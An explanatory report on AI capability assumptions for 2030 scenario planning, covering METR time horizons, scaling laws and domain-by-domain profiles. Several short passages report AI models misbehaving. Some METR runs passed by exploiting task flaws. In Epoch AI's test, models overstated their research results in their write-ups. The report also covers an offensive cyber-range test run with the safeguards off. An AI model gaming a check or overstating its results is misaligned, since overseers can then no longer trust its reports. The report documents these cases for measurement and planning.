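# Capability uncertainty in AI scenarios for 2030: speed of progress, human-level domains, and limits from compute, data and algorithms

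## What the capability question in a 2030 scenario asks

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can predict. Planners describe several plausible futures and work out how a policy or investment would fare in each. Governments and international bodies now do this for artificial intelligence. Anyone writing AI scenarios for 2030 has to decide early on how capable AI will be by then, and much of the rest depends on that decision. A labour ministry, for example, needs to know whether the AI in a scenario is a useful office assistant or a system that outperforms specialists at nearly everything, because the two would affect jobs very differently.

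### Scenarios, forecasts and critical uncertainties

A scenario is a coherent description of one plausible future, used to test plans rather than to make a prediction. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, collected statements about what a scenario is from the scenario-planning literature and found that the field agrees more than its members claim. A scenario concerns the future and the outside forces at work there. It is plausible, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set of real alternatives. The alternatives matter because a single story about 2030 gives a planner nothing to compare it with.

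*The Futures Toolkit* (UK Government Office for Science, 2024) describes forecasting models as projections of historical trends. An analyst can vary the assumptions to get high, middle and low figures, but the model still relies on a fixed view of how the system works, so it becomes less reliable the further ahead it projects. Scenarios, by contrast, allow the system itself to change. The toolkit illustrates this with a cone that widens towards the future, with the continuation of current trends as its centre line.

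The distinction is less clear for AI in 2030. The toolkit advises looking at least five years ahead, and generally ten to twenty, but a set of scenarios written in 2026 about 2030 covers only about four. Past trends are still quite informative over such a short period, and scenario writers use them. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD (the intergovernmental economic organisation), extrapolates trends to make its scenarios concrete, and also draws on expert interviews and a literature review.

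Scenario writers cannot vary everything at once, so they need a way to choose. In the toolkit's method, workshop participants list the forces that might shape the subject and place each on a grid by its importance and the certainty of its outcome. Planners should act now on important forces whose outcomes are clear. They build scenarios from critical uncertainties, which are forces that matter greatly to the future under study and whose outcomes are highly uncertain.

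### The three questions and where they came from

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) is based on six critical uncertainties. Capability is the first. The others are distribution and model access (who develops the best AI and who can use it), security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation.

On capability, the Office asks how rapidly AI will "improve beyond today's capabilities", in which domains it will "match or exceed humans", and whether inputs such as compute, data or algorithms will constrain progress.

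These questions are hard to answer separately. A shortage of inputs would slow progress, and the speed of progress means little without naming the domain, since AI improves faster in some domains than in others. The Office's three capability trajectories therefore cover speed, domains and limits together. In the slowest, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030, held back by limited compute, the limits of current model designs and a lack of good datasets for specialised work. In the middle trajectory, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In the fastest, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, after automated AI research has set off rapid self-improvement.

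The two official bodies disagree about how slow progress could be. The Office expects AI in 2030 to be substantially more capable than in 2026 even in its slowest case. Hobbs and colleagues, using information up to October 2025, also considered it plausible that progress would stall at roughly the level of that time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a scenario writer can no longer assume a stall at that level, but can still assume one that begins in 2027 or 2028.

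Beneath the three questions the Government Office for Science lists eight sub-uncertainties. Three of them concern what AI systems can do:

- Generality and autonomy: how wide a range of tasks a system can handle, and for how long it can work unaided. Success at checkable tasks such as coding may not carry over to forming hypotheses or designing experiments.
- Adaptability and continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skills from experience after deployment. The Office's evidence is that a model learns only from what its users put in front of it or from periodic retraining, and retraining can make it forget earlier behaviour.
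- Understanding and interacting with the physical world, where robots face hardware limits and a shortage of data.

The question about inputs covers compute, data and algorithmic efficiency. Two other sub-uncertainties could change the pace of everything else. The first is whether AI will do the work of developing AI, in which case each generation could help build the next one faster. However, the Office notes that human decision-making would become the slowest step in a highly automated laboratory if AI cannot produce original insights or handle work that is hard to check. The second is convergence with other technologies. For example, neuroscience might suggest better model designs, and quantum computing might speed up drug discovery.

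The question about inputs has not always been treated as part of capability. The Government Office for Science built its first set of scenarios for the November 2023 AI Safety Summit and published it in April 2025 as *AI 2030 Scenarios*. The set had five critical uncertainties and placed shortages of data and compute under "Ownership, access, and constraints". One end of that axis combined control by big technology firms with a constrained supply of data, chips and algorithms, while the other combined open access with plentiful supply. Scarcity was therefore tied to who owned AI and had no fixed relation to how good it was. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" scored five out of five for capability and one for access, while "AI Disappoints" scored one for both.

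After comments from peer reviewers, the Government Office for Science moved constraints into capability for its 2026 scenarios, reasoning that the two correlate more directly. Constraints fit better there if the aim is to explain why progress might slow. But chips also affect how many people can use a finished model, and the Office warns that the compute, data and energy needed for widespread use could be a significant constraint in many futures. If a scenario has a highly capable model but too few chips to run it everywhere, the shortage belongs under adoption.

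Whether capability is a critical uncertainty depends on who is planning. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed advanced AI and kept only the three high-capability scenarios, because it wanted to examine how the country would deploy and govern such systems. This focused the exercise, but it also meant the exercise could not show how a slowdown in AI progress would affect the department's plans.

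### Compute, data and algorithms

Compute is the computing work that developers use to train, test or run AI. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in chips. Data is the material a model learns from, such as text, images, code or records of attempts at a task. Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for training it.

A modern AI model stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of data, typically by guessing the next word of a text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model tries tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Running the trained model, which is called inference, also takes compute.

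According to the Government Office for Science, progress came mainly from putting more compute and data into pretraining until mid-2024, and the largest gains have since come from later stages of training. Hobbs and colleagues trace the change to OpenAI's o1 models of 2024, which used extra inference compute to work through problems step by step. Developers used reinforcement learning on problems with known answers to make models better at this step-by-step work. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also describes an increasing role for learning at inference time.

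"Compute" and "data" each cover several things that could run short separately. A lack of new human writing would hurt pretraining, while reinforcement learning depends more on a supply of tasks whose results a machine can check. A developer short of chips has to choose between training new models and serving customers with existing ones.

### What it means for one input to bind

A scaling law is an observed regularity that relates a model's performance to the size of the model, the amount of training data and the compute used. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text (lower is better), and fitted this formula:

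L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, since no model can predict human writing perfectly. The term with N is the error added by having too small a model, and the term with D is the error added by training it on too little text. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers estimated from their runs. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations.

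Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a loss of 2.00, the sum of a floor of 1.70, a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25. Suppose also that both exponents are one third, so multiplying model size or the amount of training text by eight halves the corresponding penalty. If the developer then gets eight times the compute, using it to make the model eight times larger lowers the loss to 1.975. Using it to train on eight times as much text lowers the loss to 1.875, which is five times the improvement for the same compute.

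If no more text exists, the developer can get only the small gain, and even an infinitely large model would not get below 1.95. Data is then the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage limits the pace of progress at a given time, so that adding more of the other inputs helps little. The binding constraint can change. If the developer found 125 times as much text, the two penalties would be equal, and enlarging the model would help as much as adding data.

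DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. Gopher had too little data for its size, but not because developers had run out of text. They had been following earlier research, which advised using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. Correcting that advice removed the shortage without using more compute.

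Chinchilla is therefore also an example of algorithmic progress. Better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs for a given result, and Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. So a scenario writer who counts chips and tokens but assumes algorithms won't improve will tend to predict limits too early.

Scaling laws are also less reliable than their name suggests. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the Chinchilla formula on the data behind it. The formula fitted the full set of runs well, but when it was fitted to smaller runs and used to predict larger ones, its errors grew with the gap in compute. Predictions for 2030 require the same kind of extrapolation. Loss also measures only how well a model predicts text, and as Hobbs and colleagues point out, nothing in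 the theory guarantees that lowering it will keep bringing improvements that people find useful.

### The starting point, and the order of the work

In December 2026 the leading models work as agents, alone or in teams, that plan a task, use software tools, check the results and continue. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Their record is weaker on open-ended work, where no test can settle whether an answer is right. A June 2026 evidence review by the Government Office for Science also listed reliability, lasting learning after deployment and general-purpose robotics among the unsolved problems. AI capability in 2026 is thus already very uneven, which makes it awkward to express as a single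 number.

Answering the capability question therefore starts with choosing a measure of progress, such as the length of task a model can complete, and establishing where AI stands on it now. The writer then judges, domain by domain, where AI matches people. The next step is to test each possible limit (compute, data, algorithms) and ask whether AI can speed up its own development enough to loosen them. Those answers allow the writer to calculate trajectories to 2030, build a capability scale and place each scenario on it. The writer then has to decide whether to attach probabilities to the scenarios, and keep checking them against events and revising them.

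## Choosing a measure of progress and fixing the starting point

How fast AI appears to be improving depends on the measure. For several years developers reported their models' scores on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) lists the scores of three OpenAI models: 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. These scores barely rose, but over much the same period the length of programming task that OpenAI's best model could complete rose from about 4 minutes to about 3 hours.

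MMLU scores flattened because models had nearly reached the highest score possible. About 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A benchmark (a standard test) is saturated when the best models all score near the ceiling and the differences between them could be chance. Developers then move to a harder test, whose scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a successor to MMLU, the best score rose from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for that model in September 2026, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. A scenario that defined capability by either score could not describe further improvement.

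*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic problem. AI capability has no scale on which every extra unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, one cannot say that AI has made a big leap or is improving exponentially. Scenario writers can still use a measure of progress if they say which one it is and don't mistake a curve on it for a curve of capability itself. They also need a unit that a reader in a ministry can picture, which is the main appeal of measuring AI in hours of human work.

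### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do unaided. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes human experts. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives two reasons for using this measure. AI agents often had the skill for each step of a job but struggled to string many steps together, and the time a task took human experts strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

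METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can score. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took while checking the task.

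The model then attempts the same tasks. METR connects it to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the task, and rescore them. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of task length, high for short tasks and low for long ones:

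p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and k is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The curve with H = 4 hours and k = 1 passes through all three points. The model's 50% time horizon is four hours, and its 80% horizon is one hour. If its successor has H = 8 hours and the same k, the 80% horizon rises to two hours, and the chance of success on a sixteen-hour task rises from 20% to about 33%.

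To measure the speed of progress, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the horizon's doubling time.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person four hours, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. That person is assumed to be a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, and someone who knows it well would need less time. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share them out.

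### Where the estimates are weak

The method needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 METR was running out of them. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

Claude Opus 4.6, from the AI company Anthropic, followed a month later. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have turned an estimate of 14.5 hours into 8 or 20. In May METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours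 were unreliable. When METR's suite saturates, the intervals widen until they rule out very little, rather than the scores bunching together as they did on MMLU.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would set aside the weeks it takes.

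The analysis adds its own uncertainty. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less (METR 2026). The 80% horizon is even less reliable. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so its top and bottom cannot be fitted separately (METR 2026). When a model gets better at very long tasks, its curve flattens, which can lower its 80% horizon even though it has got no worse at anything. A separate reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, concludes that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

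Doubling times depend heavily on where the trend line starts. METR's January 2026 estimates give a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks matters too. For the period since 2023, the older task suite gave 165 days rather than 131.

Part of the apparent speed may come from the choice of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the new fit, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' horizons passed through this range between the releases of GPT-4 in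 March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. A trend line that starts in 2023 therefore includes a period when horizons were unusually easy to lengthen. The 89-day figure is less affected by this, but it is based on only two years of models.

### The November 2026 update

METR replaced the saturated suite with a new one on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The new suite has more open-ended tasks, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old one.

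*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press article drawing on a report in The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. "About a working week" is a rounded figure given without an uncertainty interval, so a scenario writer should read it as 40 hours with a wide margin either way.

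The two numbers fit the older data. In January, METR estimated 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Reaching 40 hours by September 2026 takes about three and a half doublings in 13 months, or one every 3.7 months. The two estimates come from different suites, so this is only a rough check, but it shows no sign of a slowdown over the past year.

Results on the open-ended tasks were very different. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The 3.6-month doubling time thus describes progress on verifiable tasks, whose results someone can check quickly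 and objectively. No comparable rate exists for judgement, and one cannot be calculated from a result of zero useful designs, because models could improve a good deal before producing the first useful design, just as early models could improve while still guessing on MMLU. The next section discusses which domains of work this affects.

METR ran its own robustness checks, and an outside analyst published another set nine days later. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, accounts for human times that rest on a few attempts or a guess, and for people who tried a task and failed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic timing error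 as large as the typical difference between two workers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time, because it moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best programmers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it does. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

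### Whether the horizon describes real work

The sharpest criticism of the time horizon is that benchmarks overstate its length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the benchmark method gave 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

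These ratios probably overstate the gap. Naam's benchmark figures were converted from another index, not measured by METR, so they carry any errors in the conversion. Some requests are also impossible, an objection Naam's post discusses. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but employees ask for things that no one could do with the information given. If a fifth of all requests were like that, no model could reach 80% success at any task length.

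The direction of the gap is much better supported than its size. METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program runs tests on it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A 40-hour horizon therefore doesn't support a scenario's claim that "AI does a week of an employee's work".

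METR has found similar exponential growth in other domains, at very different absolute levels. A critic of METR's chart, writing in the AI publication Transformer, disputes that this is independent confirmation, because many of the other benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and the leading companies train their models hard on all of them. If the benchmarks share errors, the agreement between their trends is weaker evidence than it appears.

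### A combined index and perplexity

Epoch AI's own measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score. A statistical model jointly estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through overlapping results from other models. The index can therefore outlast any single benchmark, as long as developers keep producing harder ones.

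Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162. The order changes in versions of the index for particular subjects. Astra has a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering is below Fable 5.1's 167. A planner cannot tell what a point on this scale means in practice, and Lewis's objection applies in full, because four points near the top may not represent the same improvement as four points lower down.

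The index is more useful for detecting a change of pace, especially alongside other measures. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools. That comparison is weak because there is only about a year of earlier data, but it is a reason not to assume that every ability has sped up.

A third candidate needs no tasks at all. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as the yardstick, as The Next Web reported. Perplexity restates the loss described in the first section, the score for how badly a model predicts text:

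perplexity = e^L

L is the average loss per token. A loss of 2.00 gives a perplexity of 7.4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Lowering the loss to 1.875 brings perplexity down to 6.5. Measuring loss takes few resources and no human timings, and fresh text can replace any that has leaked into training data. Models must be compared on the same text, with a correction if they divide it into tokens differently.

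Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gave Anthropic's figures on the measure but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The first criticism nearly rules out the measure for scenario work, because the later stages of training, which now bring the largest gains, can make a model much better at completing tasks without improving its prediction of text. Perplexity can help show whether pretraining is slowing down, but it is a poor guide to what AI will be able to do in 2030.

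### Fixing the baseline

A writer who chooses the time horizon still has to decide which date to start from, which success rate to use, and whether to count models that the public cannot use. These choices change the starting value, and if the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, multiplying that value by f moves every later milestone by log₂(f) doubling times. The table applies this formula to three differences already described, using the 3.6-month doubling time from November 2026 and the roughly seven-month doubling time for the period since 2019.

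| Difference in the starting point | Factor | Shift at 3.6 months | Shift at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic error in human timings (ErnestScribbler) | 2.3 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% (the worked example) | 4 | 7 months | 14 months |
| In-house work instead of benchmark tasks (Naam) | 33–41 | 18–19 months | 35–38 months |

Errors in the doubling time matter more, because they compound. Between September 2026 and the end of 2030, the horizon would double about 14 times at the faster rate and 7 times at the slower, so the resulting horizons would differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The trend's shape is also uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible curves that matched past data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

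The starting date matters most when a new model lands well off the trend. In January 2026 the best model METR had measured was Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting that month that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20. Opus 4.6 arrived two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, a gain that would have taken nearly nine months at the trend's seven-month doubling time. By March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Two sets of scenarios using the seven-month trend, one starting from January and the other from March, would have been about six months apart through 2030.

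A 50% success rate is better for tracking progress because METR can measure the horizon most reliably at that rate. But a department deciding what to delegate to AI will want to know the horizon at 80% or higher, and a scenario should state that figure separately. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. It reports very similar trends at 50% and 80%, which would mean that switching between them changes the dates but not the pace. Naam's in-house figures are a reason to doubt that this also holds for real work.

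The gap between public and unreleased models is the hardest to pin down. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw some of Anthropic's internal models, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz argues in a commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that the public models alone could fit a single jump, with the Mythos model, and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models make that reading untenable. Including them raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9. On a steadily rising index, progress that takes 49 months at the slower rate would take 44 at the faster one. A later section covers how much of the speed-up comes from AI doing AI research.

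In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of forum comments, dprkay (2026) gives a less dramatic reading of the same chart, pointing out that two of the internal models share dates with public ones and lead them by only 1.6–1.7 index points, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay thinks a jump with Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fits the data quite well. However, dprkay takes these two internal models to be versions of the same pretrained models that the public already had, so the three-week figure may not apply to a whole new generation of models.

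The purpose of the scenario should determine which models to count. For a labour ministry, public models are the right baseline, because employers can only use what is on sale. Scenarios about security or AI research need to start from the strongest models that companies hold, released or not, and that starting point will have to be a range.

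## Judging in which domains AI matches people

METR's doubling time describes verifiable tasks, mostly in software, but a labour ministry also wants to know about nurses, lorry drivers and policy advisers. A capability profile scores each domain of ability separately, because AI can be far ahead of people in one domain and far behind in another. In November 2026, for example, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, and California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because several had driven into a construction closure. The usual shortcut of naming a year when AI reaches "human level" leaves out these differences.

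### Comparator, reliability and conditions

Before scoring a domain, a scenario writer has to decide which people to compare AI with. The Government Office for Science compares it with a competent human assistant in its slowest trajectory, an average human in the middle one and experts in the fastest. Even the slowest trajectory has AI beating experts in verifiable domains such as software engineering, so it compares AI with experts in some domains and with an assistant in others.

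"Average human" is a weak standard for skilled work. The average person can't draft a lease or read an X-ray, so AI could meet that standard at both tasks and still be worse than any paralegal or radiographer. For questions about jobs, AI is better compared with the average person who does the work for a living. A hospital that wants AI to read scans without a doctor's review would need to compare it with experts.

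A system can outperform experts and still be unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the best models beat people with PhDs in biology by up to 60% on open-ended biology questions. The experts scored only 38%, so a model 60% better would score about 61% and still lose roughly two marks in every five.

The reliability a task needs depends on how serious a failure would be and whether anyone would catch it. Errors also accumulate over long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing twenty steps without a mistake, assuming its errors are independent and it never corrects one.

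The conditions cover the tools and information AI gets, how tidy the setting is, and whether a person can step in. A usable entry might read: "In 2030, given the full case file, AI drafts planning decisions as well as an average planning officer in 95% of cases, and an officer checks each draft." The wording is clumsy, but a planning department can test a staffing policy against it, which it can't do with the term "human-level AI".

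### The OECD's nine indicators

In mid-2025 the OECD published a ready-made framework for such profiles, *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. It scores abilities rather than tasks, because a modern economy contains thousands of tasks and most of them need several abilities at once. The nine domains are:

- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
- creativity
- metacognition and critical thinking, which includes judging one's own reasoning and knowing what one doesn't know
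- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- physical manipulation
- robotic intelligence, the ability to act independently in a natural environment

Each domain has a scale from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers tasks AI mastered long ago, such as keyword search, and level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them. The experts used formal tests where they existed and relied on their own judgement where they didn't, especially for social interaction and creativity.

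At level 2 of the OECD's problem-solving scale, AI solves problems stated in the technical terms of a field. At level 3 it can start from a description in everyday language, and at level 4 it can identify which problems need solving in a complex social setting. The levels therefore depend more on how poorly defined a problem is than on how difficult it is. By the OECD's wording, proving the Riemann hypothesis is a level 2 task, because mathematicians have already stated the question exactly.

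The OECD's experts scored the best AI systems of November 2024 at 3 in language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory, and at 2 in the other five domains. These scores look remarkably close together, given that AI's abilities are known to be uneven. The OECD says this is partly because it built the scales with the steps AI had already taken at the lower levels and the remaining steps at the upper levels, so most scores were bound to fall near the middle.

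The ratings also describe the best system in each domain, and that system can differ between domains. The OECD's example of level 3 creativity is AlphaZero, a Google program that plays board games, but it considered language models typical of level 2. A scenario about general-purpose models would therefore have had to start from level 2 for creativity. To earn a level, a system must show most of what the level describes "consistently and reliably". Language models only just reached level 3 for language because they still made things up and reasoned poorly.

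The OECD acknowledges that its scales compare AI with different groups of people. Level 5 in vision means seeing as well as a person, but level 5 in creativity means producing work as good as that of world-class creators, with the general population at level 4. Reaching level 5 is therefore a much greater achievement in some domains than in others.

Despite these problems, the framework can connect an AI scenario to actual jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a 2026 working paper, compares the nine-domain profile of current AI with the abilities each occupation requires. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for occupations that depend on contextual judgement, understanding other people and taking responsibility.

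The scores are now two years old. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* said that they needed updating for the systems of 2025 and that a revision was planned for early 2026, but Hobbs and colleagues still started from the 2024 scores in February 2026. Anyone writing scenarios now has to update them with newer evidence.

### The evidence in December 2026

AI has most clearly outdone the best specialists in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The refutation came with a software-checked proof, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found without human input. Reliability hardly matters here,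 because one correct proof is enough and the checker rejects the failures.

In software, METR's 40-hour horizon contrasts with the models' failure to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee largely because METR's tasks are self-contained, while Epoch AI took its tasks from its own everyday work.

AI has improved even faster at cybersecurity. According to AISI, models in early 2024 completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks, and in 2025 a model first completed a task that typically requires ten years of experience. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had compromised a simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. However, nobody was defending it, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given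 them extra starting access. These results support a very high score for attacking an undefended network, but the score for attacking a company with an active security team is less certain.

Results in laboratory science are more mixed. AISI found models up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting experiments, yet models still struggled to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish, for example because they joined sequences in the wrong order. The tests covered models only up to October 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a Nature news report. A low success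 rate can still be useful because a laboratory can test designs in batches. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of ten has a 69% chance of containing at least one that binds.

AI is much weaker at open-ended research judgement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a failure of metacognition as well as of research.

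There is little evidence on social interaction, and most of it is old. The OECD gave GPT-4o a 2 because it had a strong social memory but no body, no sense of identity and limited perception of social cues. Few tests cover the whole ability. AISI has measured a rise in models' power to persuade people, but persuasion is only one part of social interaction, and a chatbot can be persuasive without being able to tell when to interrupt a meeting. Given these gaps, a range reflects the evidence better than a single score.

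Driving has some of the best evidence of any physical skill. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The analysis is the company's own, but it makes a sensible comparison and measures real harm. The freeway ban of 11 November shows a limit of this result. It came after several cars entered a closed construction zone and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A week later, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. A profile could fairly rate driverless cars above the average driver on the streets where they operate, and give freeway roadworks a separate, lower rating.

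Waymo's record doesn't apply to robots in general. When the OECD gave manipulation a 2 in 2024, the typical system was a robotic arm in a highly controlled factory. The best autonomous robots, such as delivery robots, could not reliably complete multi-step tasks or work with people. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science still expected conventional robots to dominate in the near term.

### Why checkable work improves fastest

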